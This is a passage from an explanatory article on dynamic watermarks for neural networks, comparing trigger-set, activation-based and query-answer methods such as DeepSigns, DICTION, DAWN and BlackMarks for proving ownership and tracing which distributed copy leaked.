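# Dynamic watermarks for tracing copies of neural networks, and the attacks that hide or remove them

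## What is a watermark in a neural network, and what makes it dynamic?

A watermark in a neural network is a hidden mark that the network's owner adds, usually during training, and can later look for in a network whose origin is in doubt. The idea comes from digital media, where owners have long hidden marks in images, audio and video. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) made what they believed was the first attempt to watermark a neural network. Their watermark was static, meaning the owner could read it from the network's stored numbers without running the network. A dynamic watermark appears only in the network's behavior when it runs.

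Typically, a company trains a network at great expense and distributes copies to customers or installs them on devices. Months later, it finds an online service whose answers closely resemble those of its own network. The company wants to know whether the service runs a copy and, if so, whose copy it was. Finding out whose copy leaked is called tracing, and a watermark used for it must do more than show who owns the network.

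Something close to this happened in January 2024, when a language model named miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, who blamed an employee of an early customer for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. In the quoted statement, Mensch does not say what kind of watermark it was or whether Mistral needed it to find the employee.

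A service that runs another company's model may also have the right to do so. In March 2026, the makers of the coding tool Cursor confirmed that they had built its new model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after users spotted references to Kimi (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot replied that Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

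### What a network offers to a mark

A network's weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate values that each layer computes from an input, so they differ from input to input. Most research on watermarks concerns classification, in which the network computes a probability for each class on a fixed list (such as "cat" and "truck") and outputs the most likely one. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers.

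People who receive a copy of a network usually change it. Fine-tuning is further training, often for a new task, and it shifts the weights. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, both so that the network can run on weaker hardware. Any of these changes can damage a watermark, even when made without ill intent. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists them among the changes that ownership marks are designed to survive, along with distillation, which trains a new network on the answers of the old one. Distillation used to imitate someone else's network without permission is usually called model extraction.

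How the owner reads a watermark depends on their access to the network. White-box reading uses the network's weights or activations. Black-box reading means sending inputs and looking at the answers, which is normally all that users of an online service can do.

Marks also differ in how much information they carry. A test for a zero-bit mark shows only whether the mark is present. A multi-bit mark carries a string of N bits, which can take 2ᴺ values, so it can hold a serial number. When each distributed copy has its own string, that string is the copy ID.

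### The static mark of 2017

Uchida and colleagues put their mark into a single convolutional layer, a layer that applies a set of small filters across an image. They averaged the layer's weights over the filters, so that reordering the filters would not disturb the mark. That left a list of numbers w, 576 of them in the smallest layer they used. The secret key is a table X of random numbers with one row for each bit of the mark. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry in row j and adds up the products:

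bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise.

Training with an extra term in the loss, E = E₀ + λEᵣ, writes the mark into the network. E₀ measures errors on the network's real task, Eᵣ measures how far the bits read from the network are from the intended ones, and λ (0.01 in the experiments) sets how much Eᵣ counts. This works because a large network has many settings of its weights that do the task about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that also carries the mark. As a shortcut, Uchida and colleagues tried altering the weights of a finished network without regard to its task. Whenever this made every bit readable, the error rate on test images rose from 8.04% to at least 10.57%.

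Embedding the mark during training did not reduce accuracy. A network that sorted small colour pictures into ten classes carried 256 bits and had a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% without the mark. All 256 bits survived fine-tuning and the pruning of 65% of the marked layer's weights. When 80% were pruned, only two bits were wrong. These results are for a small image classifier of almost a decade ago, and accidental damage is easier to survive than a deliberate attack. Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, warn that once somebody has identified a static mark, smoothing the weights or adversarial training can remove it. They still put their own mark in the weights, as a sequence that is harder to guess.

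Tracing copies was a proposed use of neural network watermarks from the start. Uchida and colleagues suggested that an owner could fine-tune a different mark into each copy to track who had received it. But reading such a mark requires the model's weights, which the operator of a suspect service has no reason to hand over.

### What "dynamic" refers to

Li, Wang and Barni (2021) give the standard definition in *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques*. They point out that training writes both static and dynamic watermarks into the weights, and they distinguish the two by where the owner looks for the mark. The owner reads a static mark by inspecting the weights, and a dynamic mark by feeding in chosen inputs and observing the effect. Only dynamic marks can therefore be read with black-box access, though a dynamic mark may also require white-box access.

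When the mark lies in the activations, the owner needs both the secret inputs and access to the network's internal layers to check for it. One version of DeepSigns (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) works this way. The system is based on the contrast between weights, which are fixed, and activations, which change with the data.

More often, the mark is in the network's answers. The owner prepares a trigger set, a secret collection of inputs with labels that an unmarked network would be unlikely to give, and trains the network on these along with its ordinary data. To test a suspect service, the owner sends it the trigger inputs and counts how many answers match the labels. If the labels were drawn at random from ten classes, an unmarked network should match about one in ten by luck, while a marked one should match nearly all. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional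 Computing Classifiers* (2026) applies this design to classifiers that represent their data as very long vectors, using synthetic trigger inputs generated from a secret key.

In DAWN, a system by Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), "dynamic" refers to when the mark is created. A prediction service gives wrong answers to a small share of each client's queries, for example under 0.5%. If a client trains an imitation of the network on those answers, the imitation learns the errors too. Only the imitation carries the mark, not the service's own network, and its particular errors identify the client.

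The term "dynamic watermark" also has a meaning unrelated to protecting neural networks. In *Deep Learning-Based Dynamic Watermarking for Secure Signal Authentication*, Ferdowsi and Saad (2017) hide bits in the readings that Internet of Things sensors send to a central computer, which raises an alarm if the bits it extracts are wrong. They call this dynamic because the hidden bits change from one stretch of signal to the next, so that an eavesdropper cannot recover the key by adding up many recordings. A neural network hides and reads the bits, but the watermark is in the signal. Searches for dynamic watermarks and small devices will return papers on both uses of the term.

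Even researchers in the field use "static" and "dynamic" inconsistently. Sangeeth and colleagues define marks in activations as static, but a few pages later they list DeepSigns, which marks activations, among the dynamic methods. Li and colleagues' criterion avoids this inconsistency because it depends only on whether one has to run the network to read the mark.

### Two meanings of "anti-detection"

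An anti-detection attack is any step a thief takes to make the owner's watermark test fail. In query-time evasion, the thief leaves the watermark in place and interferes with the test by blocking the owner's inputs, altering them or refusing to answer. In a removal attack, the thief changes or retrains the network until the watermark is gone. As early as 2019, *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* criticised previous schemes for failing against evasion.

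The paper on TADW, a scheme for traceable dynamic watermarks, uses "antidetection" to mean designing test inputs, or triggers, that the holder of the copy cannot tell from ordinary ones. "Trigger concealment" is a less ambiguous name for this defence, because "antidetection" can also mean the attack it counters, in which a thief tries to stop the owner from detecting the mark. Synthetic triggers are easier for the thief to spot because they are designed to resemble nothing the network normally receives.

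### Fidelity, robustness and capacity

Li and colleagues describe watermarking as a conflict between fidelity, robustness and capacity. Fidelity is how well the marked network keeps its accuracy, robustness is how well the mark survives changes to the network, and capacity is the number of bits the mark carries. They conflict because all three use the same limited spare room in the network. The obvious ways to make a bit robust are to spread it over many weights or to add redundant bits that let the owner correct errors, and both leave less space for the message.

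In the 2017 method, for example, a layer that offered 576 averaged weights held a 1,024-bit mark without error, but at 2,048 bits, by Li and colleagues' figures, 28% were wrong. A layer twice the size held 2,048 bits without error, and one four times the size held 4,096. Marks in larger layers were also harder to overwrite. In a preliminary test, Uchida and colleagues wrote a second 256-bit mark over the first, as a thief who knew the method but lacked the key might do. This corrupted 30.9% of the original bits in the smallest layer, 8.6% in the middle layer and 0.4% in the largest. Guessing would get about 50% of the bits wrong.

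It is less clear how much fidelity suffers. *CSF* (2026), a paper on identifying image generators, claims that mixing triggers into the training data inevitably degrades a network's performance. "Inevitably" seems too strong for watermarks in general, given the 2017 result and Li and colleagues' remark that an extra term in the loss can even help by making the network less likely to merely memorise its training data.

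Black-box marks can carry the least information. A label chosen from ten classes conveys at most about 3.3 bits, and each additional trigger requires the network to learn another odd answer. Li and colleagues observe that black-box marks are more often zero-bit for this reason.

A zero-bit watermark is enough to prove ownership, but tracing is harder because the owner has to tell the copies apart. Numbering a million phones takes at least 20 bits (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), but with only 20, nearly every possible string would belong to some phone, and a single misread bit would almost always point to an innocent customer. Copy IDs therefore have to be longer, so that any two differ in several places, and they have to survive whatever the thief does to the network. The owner could instead give every copy its own zero-bit mark and test a leaked network for each one, but with a million marks to check,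 even a one-in-a-million false positive rate would produce about one false accusation per leak.

### Marks in generated text, and fingerprints

Much of the public discussion of AI watermarks is about marking what a model produces, whereas a model watermark marks the network itself. A text watermark, for example, nudges a language model's choice of words so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-made. In *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two kinds by purpose. They class even methods that train a text watermark into the model's weights as text watermarking, because the aim is to trace the text.

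Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, distinguish watermarking from the closely related technique of fingerprinting by whether the owner modifies the network. A watermark is added to the network, while a fingerprint is a property the network already has, so fingerprinting also works on models released without any mark. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, take multiple-choice questions and search for added text that flips the original model's answer to a preselected, unlikely letter. Models derived from the original tend to flip the same way, and independently trained ones mostly do not. Across four families of language models, the method scored 0.986 on average, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

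A fingerprint can also leave a dispute open. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis comparing Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The Decoder reported that the analysis found strong similarities in the distribution of the models' attention parameters, which are a subset of their weights. The group had no planted mark to check this resemblance against. Huawei's laboratory replied that it had developed the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

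The vocabulary has shifted here too. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both approaches, "intrinsic" for the measured kind and "invasive" for the inserted kind, so a recent paper on language models may call an ordinary trigger-set watermark a fingerprint. The older distinction is important for tracing. If a company gives the same unmodified network to a thousand customers, every copy has the same intrinsic fingerprint, and no measurement can tell them apart. The owner has to make the copies differ before distributing them.

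## How is a watermark put into a network's behaviour and read back?

Training puts a dynamic watermark into a network. Depending on the method, it shapes the network's answers or its activations. The owner does this training, except in one method where whoever imitates the owner's service does it.

The basic methods date from 2018 and 2019. Experiments on these methods and a 2025 successor mostly used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. The percentages below are some evidence of how the mechanisms work, but they do not transfer to large language models.

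### Wrong answers to secret inputs

When an owner trains an image classifier on a trigger set T along with its ordinary data, the training minimises the sum of two losses:

E = Σ ℓ(F(x), y) + Σ ℓ(F(x), T_L(x))

Here F(x) is the network's output, T_L(x) is the wrong label the owner assigned to trigger x, and ℓ measures how far an output is from a label. The first sum runs over the ordinary data with their correct labels y, and the second over the triggers. The training algorithm treats both sums alike. If a trigger shows a cat and its assigned label is "truck", each pass over the data pushes the weights slightly towards outputting "truck" for that one picture, just as it pushes them towards "cat" for the other cat pictures.

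This works because most networks have far more weights than their task needs. Szyller and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit even arbitrary labels. When a few dozen triggers are mixed into tens of thousands of ordinary pictures, the network memorises the triggers as isolated exceptions and its other answers barely change.

The owner has to choose the wrong labels in advance. Every network makes mistakes, and many on strange inputs, so an error on a trigger proves little. Chance is a much less plausible explanation when the network gives the specific wrong answers the owner chose. The list of triggers and labels is the secret key, and the number of matches needed to identify a copy depends on the number of triggers and classes.

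### Why this is a backdoor

A network has a backdoor if it works normally except on certain inputs, where it gives answers its trainer chose. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking* (2019) describes how the idea began as an attack on outsourced training. In this attack, a company pays somebody with more computing power to train a model, and gets back one that does the task well but misclassifies any input containing a particular trigger.

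Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, reused the attack as a watermark and gave a formal definition. Let f(x) be the correct label of x. A backdoor is a pair (T, T_L) with T_L(x) ≠ f(x) for every trigger, and a network M has that backdoor if, for some small ε,

Pr[M(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for inputs outside T, and

Pr[M(x) ≠ T_L(x)] ≤ ε for inputs in T.

A network with a trigger-set watermark meets both conditions, so it is backdoored under this definition, whatever its owner intended. The definition also allows inputs for which f is undefined, such as a picture that shows none of the classes, and counts any label for them as wrong. Adi and colleagues assume that an unmarked network labels such inputs at random.

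Unlike an attacker, an owner needs a backdoor to last as well as work, so Adi and colleagues define a "strong" backdoor with two requirements. Two trigger sets drawn at random should almost never overlap, and for somebody who does not know the triggers, removing the backdoor should take at least as much effort as training an accurate network from scratch. They deliberately exclude thieves who destroy the network's accuracy along with the mark, since the result is worthless, and thieves with enough data and computing power to train their own network, since they do not need a stolen copy. A particular network may not meet these requirements.

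The owner can train the backdoor into a finished network or include the triggers in training from the start. According to Szyller and colleagues, Adi and colleagues found that how easily the watermark can be removed depends heavily on which method the owner uses. This is a problem for tracing, because a company with a thousand customers is unlikely to train a thousand networks from scratch.

A further difficulty is that the owner's proof can destroy the mark. Anybody who learns the triggers during a dispute can train the network to answer them correctly. Adi and colleagues respond with commitments, a cryptographic tool that works like a sealed envelope: the owner can hand one over without revealing what is inside, and cannot change the contents afterwards. Their scheme consists of three algorithms:

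- KeyGen produces a secret marking key and a public verification key.
- Mark trains the mark into the network.
- Verify takes both keys and a suspect network, and returns yes or no.

If the public key contains commitments to the triggers, the owner can later show that the triggers existed before the dispute began. The commitments also make it harder for someone to search a stranger's network for odd answers and present them as their own trigger set. Running Verify on its own still requires a third party who will keep the marking key secret, but Adi and colleagues also define a publicly verifiable version, in which the owner convinces the other side through an interactive protocol without revealing that key.

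### Which inputs to use

In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018), Zhang, Gu and colleagues compared triggers made by adding small synthetic changes to the same kind of data as the training set with triggers taken from a different kind of data. According to Szyller and colleagues' summary, the networks learned both kinds of mark perfectly, and the choice of trigger affected neither accuracy on the main task nor training time.

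The kind of trigger affects what the network learns. If every trigger contains the same yellow square, the network can learn a general rule, and other pictures with a yellow square will probably produce the watermark response too. If the triggers have nothing in common except wrong labels, the network has no general rule to learn and has to memorise each one.

DeepSigns, a system by Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, generates many candidate triggers and keeps the ones that work. An owner who wants 20 triggers starts with 400 random inputs. DeepSigns accepts an input as a candidate only if its activations fall in a region that the training data left nearly empty, where a new answer should do little harm. It gives each candidate a random label and fine-tunes the network on the candidates and some of the original data, at a tenth of the original learning rate. It then discards every candidate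 that the marked network fails to give the assigned label, and every one that the original network already labelled that way, and takes the 20 triggers from the rest.

Watermarking changed accuracy only slightly. The accuracy of a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, fell from 74.72% to 74.21%. That of a classifier for handwritten digits went from 98.54% to 98.59%, a difference too small to mean much.

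### Writing bits into average activations

The 20 triggers together show only whether the mark is there. A second version of DeepSigns stores a string of bits in the activations of a hidden layer. An activation is a list of real numbers, 512 in the marked layer of the smaller test networks, so it can hold more information than a choice between ten labels.

DeepSigns first runs the training data through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer. Inputs of the same class tend to produce similar activations, which form clusters. DeepSigns models these clusters as a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, one per class in the experiments. The owner secretly selects some of the clusters and uses about 1% of the training data, drawn from those clusters, as trigger inputs. DeepSigns encodes the bits in the position of each selected cluster's centre, μ, which is the mean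 of its activations.

The owner also draws a random matrix A, with one row for each number in the activation and one column for each bit. To turn a centre into bits, DeepSigns computes

G = σ(μA), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and reads a 1 wherever G is above 0.5 and a 0 wherever it is below. Suppose, to take a toy case, that the layer has three numbers and μ = (2, −1, 0.5). If the first column of A is (0.5, −1, 2), the products add up to 3, G is about 0.95, and the bit is 1. If the second column is (−1, 0.5, 1), they add up to −2, G is about 0.12, and the bit is 0. Since σ(z) exceeds 0.5 exactly when z is positive, this is the same test as in Uchida and colleagues' static mark, with mean activations in place of averaged weights.

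At first the bits come out at random. To make them spell the owner's string b, DeepSigns fine-tunes the network with two extra terms in the loss:

E = E₀ + λ₁(Σ ‖μᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖² − Σ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²) − λ₂ Σ [b ln G + (1 − b) ln(1 − G)]

E₀ is the ordinary loss, fᵢ(x) is the activation for an input x from selected cloud i, and μⱼ is the centre of a cloud that the owner did not select. The λ₁ term moves the selected clouds away from the others and tightens them, which helps the owner later estimate their centres from a limited number of trigger inputs. The λ₂ term is large when the decoded bits differ from b, so training shifts the centres until the bits agree. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.01.

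To read the mark, the owner runs the trigger inputs through the suspect network, averages the activations for each selected class, multiplies the averages by A and applies the threshold. The owner then compares the resulting string with b. The share of bits that differ is the bit error rate, which should be zero for an intact mark and around one half for an unrelated network. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues describe getting the activations by querying a remote service, but ordinary services return only the network's final answers.

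In its own tests, DeepSigns recovered every bit of the hidden-layer mark from all three networks after 200 epochs of fine-tuning (200 passes over the data). It also simulated a thief who writes a second mark over the first. When the second mark had four times as many bits as the layer had numbers to hold them, a static mark of the 2017 kind had 52.7% of its bits wrong, which is no better than guessing, while the DeepSigns mark had no errors.

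The strings were short, though. Two of the three networks carried strings of length 4, and the third, a larger network, carried one of length 128. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues report a limit of about 64 bits for the digit classifier and 128 for the others, because longer strings lowered accuracy and caused reading errors.

### DICTION trains a network to read the mark

In *DICTION*, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025) try to store more bits and make them last. They argue that part of the problem with DeepSigns is its choice of triggers. In a 2022 preprint of *DICTION*, they explain that these are ordinary training pictures and make up only 1% of the total. The mark requires those pictures to have unusual activations, while the main task favours treating them like the other 99%. A little fine-tuning without the extra loss terms may be enough to make their activations ordinary again.

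DICTION's triggers are noise images, with each pixel value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The main task doesn't require any particular behaviour on these images, so training for it is less likely to undo what the network learns about them. DICTION also replaces the fixed matrix A with a small neural network, the reader, which converts activations into bits.

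DICTION's training scheme is adapted from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to imitate some kind of data and a discriminator to tell the imitations from real data. In DICTION, the marked network, up to the marked layer, acts as the generator by producing activations. The reader acts as the discriminator, learning to tell these activations from those of the unmarked original.

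Each round of training has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of noise pictures.
2. Feed them to the original network, which stays frozen, and to the copy that is to carry the mark. Record both sets of activations, a and a′.
3. Train the reader R to output the owner's string b when given a′, and a random string r when given a.
4. Train the copy on its ordinary task and, at the same time, to produce activations from which R outputs b.

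With δ for the distance between two strings, the two losses are

reader: λ[δ(R(a′), b) + δ(R(a), r)]

marked network: E₀ + λ δ(R(a′), b)

and λ was 1 in the experiments. The random string r prevents a trivial solution. Without it, the reader could learn to output b whatever it received, and would then "find" the mark in every network in the world. Training contrasts the marked copy with only one unmarked network, however. Bellafqira and Coatrieux's discussion of false alarms rests on this design and gives no error rate for networks that somebody else trained independently.

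The comparison with a GAN is loose. An ordinary GAN trains the generator to make the discriminator fail. Here the term δ(R(a′), b) appears in both losses, so the marked network and the reader are trained towards the same result.

The secret key consists of the marked layer's position, which activations go to the reader and in what order, the distribution of the noise, and the reader's weights. To read the mark, the owner feeds fresh noise pictures to the suspect network, passes the activations to the reader, averages each of the reader's outputs over many pictures, and rounds each average to 0 or 1. The owner doesn't have to store a trigger set and can generate as many test pictures as necessary.

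Bellafqira and Coatrieux tested DeepSigns and DICTION with 256-bit marks on four networks, two for digits and two for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The table shows each network's accuracy and the share of DeepSigns bits that were wrong after 100 epochs of fine-tuning and after an attacker wrote another 256-bit mark over the first. DICTION had no wrong bits in any of these tests.

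| Network | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, DICTION | Accuracy, DeepSigns | DeepSigns bits wrong after fine-tuning | DeepSigns bits wrong after overwriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, digits | 98.06% | 98.06% | 97.73% | 14.5% | 19.9% |
| LeNet, digits | 99.16% | 99.10% | 98.75% | 33.2% | 48.4% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.17% | 85.65% | 85.18% | 2.3% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.70% | 91.58% | 91.36% | 16.4% | 39.1% |

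DICTION's mark also survived pruning of 90 to 95% of the weights. Embedding the mark in ResNet-18 took under six minutes, compared with 49 minutes for the original training. For the two networks that classify digits, embedding took more than 70% as long as the original training.

The abstract says that accuracy stays within 0.5% of the unmarked network's, but the convolutional network lost 1.52 percentage points. The test also used 256 bits, which exceeds DeepSigns' stated capacity, so it shows that DICTION can hold more bits but not that DeepSigns would fail at the lengths it was built for.

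The size of DICTION's lead over DeepSigns also depends on how DeepSigns is set up. In the 2022 preprint, fine-tuning the fully connected digit network for 50 epochs left 52.7% of the DeepSigns bits wrong, while the same test in the 2025 version left 9.8% wrong. Between the two versions, Bellafqira and Coatrieux reduced the weight of DeepSigns' extra loss terms from 1 to 0.01, among other changes. DICTION did better both times, and I trust that ordering more than any particular error rate.

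### Marks that the imitator trains in

These marks give little protection against model extraction. The imitator never sends the secret triggers, so the new network doesn't learn their wrong labels. DAWN, a system by Szyller and colleagues, avoids this problem by making triggers out of the client's own queries.

For each input x, DAWN computes a keyed hash from x and a secret key. The hash is a 256-bit number that nobody can predict without the key. If its first 128 bits form a number smaller than r × 2¹²⁸, DAWN falsifies the answer, where r is the share of answers the owner is willing to falsify. With r = 0.426%, this happens to about one query in 235. The other 128 bits determine how DAWN shuffles the network's highest class probabilities so that a wrong class ranks first.

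DAWN uses the same key for every client, so a given input always gets the same answer, true or false, whoever sends it. If the answer could change between requests, a client could find false answers by sending the same input twice. DAWN records which of each client's queries it answered falsely, and these queries form the client's trigger set. Trigger sets differ between clients only because the clients send different inputs. If two clients sent identical inputs, their trigger sets would be identical and the mark could not be used to tell them apart.

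A client might also send slightly altered versions of the same picture and throw out any that get inconsistent answers. To prevent this, DAWN can hash a coarse summary of the input instead of the input. It makes the summary from a middle layer of the network by reducing each activation to one bit, according to whether it is above or below its median. In a test on digits, more than 85% of the falsified inputs kept both the same summary and the same predicted class under small perturbations. Szyller and colleagues hashed the raw input in their main experiments.

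The owner sets r by dividing the number of triggers needed for a reliable match by the number of queries a thief is expected to make. Szyller and colleagues assumed a service with a million clients and required the chance of a false match across all of them to be at most 2⁻⁶⁴. The number of triggers this required ranged from 27, for a network with 256 classes, to 109, for networks with ten. Published extraction attacks needed about 25,500 to 160,000 queries, which gave values of r from 0.027% to 0.426%. If a thief manages with far fewer queries than the owner estimated, they will pick up fewer triggers than planned.

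Because DAWN cannot distinguish thieves from honest customers, it gives false answers to all clients. The loss of accuracy is r times the network's original accuracy, which Szyller and colleagues put at 0.03 to 0.5%. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.7%. The average loss is small, but the errors are deliberate, and a hospital or a carmaker might object to them more than to the same number of accidental ones.

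Szyller and colleagues ran two known extraction attacks against six networks protected by DAWN. The imitations repeated between 71% and 100% of the false answers, more than the 50% the test required. Five of the six imitations were about as accurate as those made without DAWN, but the accuracy of the sixth, which imitated a digit classifier, fell from 95% to 79%.

The owner finds out which client made an imitation by sending the imitation each client's trigger set in turn. For their largest network, Szyller and colleagues estimated that checking one client takes a quarter of a second and checking 100,000 takes seven hours on a single graphics processor. The owner publishes a time-stamped commitment to each trigger set beforehand, for much the same reason as in Adi and colleagues' scheme.

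### What each method offers for tracing

Of these methods, only the ones that an owner cannot read through an ordinary online service carry a long string.

| Method | Access needed to read the mark | Who trains the marked network | Bits carried | Can the owner tell copies apart? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger set | Answers only | The owner | Presence only | Only if each copy has its own trigger set |
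| DeepSigns, hidden layer | Activations | The owner | Up to 64 or 128, depending on the network | In principle, with a different string in each copy |
| DICTION | Activations | The owner | 256 in tests | In principle, with a different string in each copy |
| DAWN | Answers only | The client who imitates the service | Presence only, for each client's trigger set | It identifies the client, if clients sent different inputs |

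Bellafqira and Coatrieux suggest that a DICTION string could encode the receiver's identity as well as the owner's, which would make it a copy ID. Reading it might be less convenient than it appears in the table, because DICTION trains a reader together with each marked network to output that network's string. An owner with a thousand copies might have to try a thousand readers on a leaked one. With DeepSigns, the owner could use the same triggers and matrix for every copy and read off whichever string comes out.

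## How can a watermark show which copy leaked?

If every copy of a network carries the same watermark, the watermark can show who owns the network but not which customer's copy leaked. To trace the leak, the owner needs inputs on which the copies behave differently.

Some systems give every copy the same trigger-set mark and also write a different copy ID into each copy's weights or activations. The owner hopes the shared mark will be strong enough proof of ownership to get access to the suspect network's internals, where the copy ID is. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) argue in *BlackCATT* that an owner cannot count on getting that access. If the copy ID appears in the network's answers instead, the owner can read it without seeing the internals.

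### Separate or shared trigger sets

The owner can give every copy its own trigger set. A leaked copy then gives the planted answers to the triggers of the customer who received it and ordinary answers to all other customers' triggers. Alternatively, the owner can use a single trigger set and train each copy to answer it differently, so the pattern of answers identifies the copy.

The second design, which uses a shared trigger set, needs far fewer queries. With a thousand customers and 100 triggers per set, an owner using separate sets may have to send 100,000 inputs to a suspect service. The owner can stop testing a customer's set after a few mismatches, but the total still grows with the number of customers. With a shared set, the owner sends 100 inputs and compares the answers with a list locally, however many customers there are.

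Sharing the same inputs across copies also saves storage, though this matters less than saving queries. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) calls separate sets inefficient to store when there are many users. In the example, the owner would keep 100,000 inputs instead of 100 inputs and a thousand short lists of labels. But disk space is cheap, and an owner who generates synthetic triggers from a secret key can recreate them when needed. Queries to somebody else's service, by contrast, cost money and may attract attention.

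Separate sets are safer than a shared set if a customer discovers the triggers in their own copy, because the discovery doesn't expose the triggers that the owner needs for other copies. This advantage shrinks when the owner looks for a leak, because the owner has to send many customers' triggers to the suspect service, and its operator can record them. With either design, the owner can hold some triggers back for later cases, which Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues give as one reason to make a shared set larger than a single accusation requires.

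### Early serial numbers and extra classes

As early as 2019, Xu, Yuan and Li proposed serial numbers for neural networks in *A novel method for identifying the deep neural network model*. They alternated between training the network to classify ordinary pictures and training it to respond to the triggers with output values from which the owner could calculate a serial number. A certification authority, an organisation that vouches for who holds a cryptographic key, would record the number and its owner.

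Because the serial number is not a class label, a rival cannot fake it by collecting a few odd classifications. But the owner needs the full list of output values to read it, and many services return only the winning class. In tests on five small classifiers of handwritten digits, every marked network produced the right number and no unmarked one did. Pruning 90% of the weights did not erase the numbers, and marking lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Xu, Yuan and Li suggested putting a different number in each of a company's products, but they compared marked networks only with unmarked ones, not with each other.

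A "serial number" can also be a password. In *Deep Serial Number* (2020), Tang, Du and Hu train each customer a separate network that works only if the customer stamps the right pattern of pixels on each input. Their digit classifier was 99.8% accurate with the pattern and 9.2% accurate without it. The pattern is mainly meant to stop a thief from using the network, but it can also identify the copy. TADW, the scheme with concealed triggers, also uses serial numbers.

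*PCPT and ACPT* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested copies against each other, but only two at a time. In PCPT, the owner films a video and assigns 100 of its frames to each customer as triggers. The owner then adds an extra class to the network, such as an eleventh for a ten-class network, and fine-tunes each copy to classify its customer's frames as that class. The owner accuses a customer, Alice, only if the suspect network puts more than 85% of her frames and less than 60% of another customer's in the extra class, with a gap of at least 40 percentage points.

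All ten copies in the test, two for each of five kinds of network, met these conditions. An unmarked ten-class network cannot trigger a false alarm because it has no eleventh class. But the two customers' marks were not always well separated. One of Alice's copies recognised 99% of Alice's frames and 48% of Bob's. Alice's and Bob's copies use the same extra output, so only the choice of frames distinguishes them, but a network can learn to assign unfamiliar video frames in general to that output. With a shared trigger set, the owner can prevent such overlaps by choosing copy IDs that differ in many places.

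ACPT, the companion scheme, packages the network with a program that runs it only for users who present a valid key image. The owner traces a stolen package by finding out which keys it accepts.

### How BlackMarks turns answers into bits

Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019), in *BlackMarks*, showed how to read a string of bits from ordinary class labels. They averaged the network's output scores for each class, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the classes into two groups, so that classes with similar scores were together. An answer from the first group counts as 0 and one from the second as 1, so each trigger carries one bit.

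To make a trigger for a 0, BlackMarks starts with a picture from the 0 group and distorts it until the original network assigns it to the 1 group. It then fine-tunes the network to put the distorted picture back in the 0 group, using a loss that counts bit errors. It makes triggers for a 1 the other way round. BlackMarks generates ten times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those that the marked network gets right but the original network and three retrained variants of it get wrong.

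Embedding strings of up to 50 bits barely changed accuracy. The ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 56.39% to between 56.28% and 56.36%. All the bits survived fine-tuning and an attempt to overwrite the mark with a second one.

BlackMarks recognises a network as the owner's only if every bit is correct. None of the 18 unmarked networks in the tests met this standard, but one ImageNet network got 49 of 50 bits right. This is probably because the correct bit for a trigger always belongs to the picture's true class, so an unrelated network that classifies the distorted pictures correctly will produce much of the owner's string. The owner therefore cannot accept even one wrong bit, and a thief can defeat the proof by changing just one, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

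BlackMarks also needs new triggers for each string, because it distorts every picture to match a particular bit. A company with a thousand customers would again need a thousand trigger sets. Chen and colleagues left tracking individual users to future work. Their earlier system, DeepMarks, tracked users, but only with white-box access.

### One trigger set, many copy IDs

In *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications*, Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens adapted BlackMarks to use a shared trigger set for networks that run on phones and Internet of Things devices. The owner of such a network has to give every user a copy and cannot train each one from scratch.

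They kept the two groups of classes. On CIFAR-10, the clustering separated the four kinds of vehicle from the six kinds of animal. But they changed the triggers. A BlackMarks trigger is built to produce one particular bit, whereas a shared trigger has to produce a 0 in some copies and a 1 in others, so the best candidates are inputs on which the original network is undecided.

To make one, Leroux and colleagues take a training picture from each group and average the two pixel by pixel. The blend may still look much more like one class than the other to the network, so they adjust its pixels by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce a chosen quantity. The network itself stays fixed. If the two pictures belong to classes i and j, the quantity to minimise over the input x is

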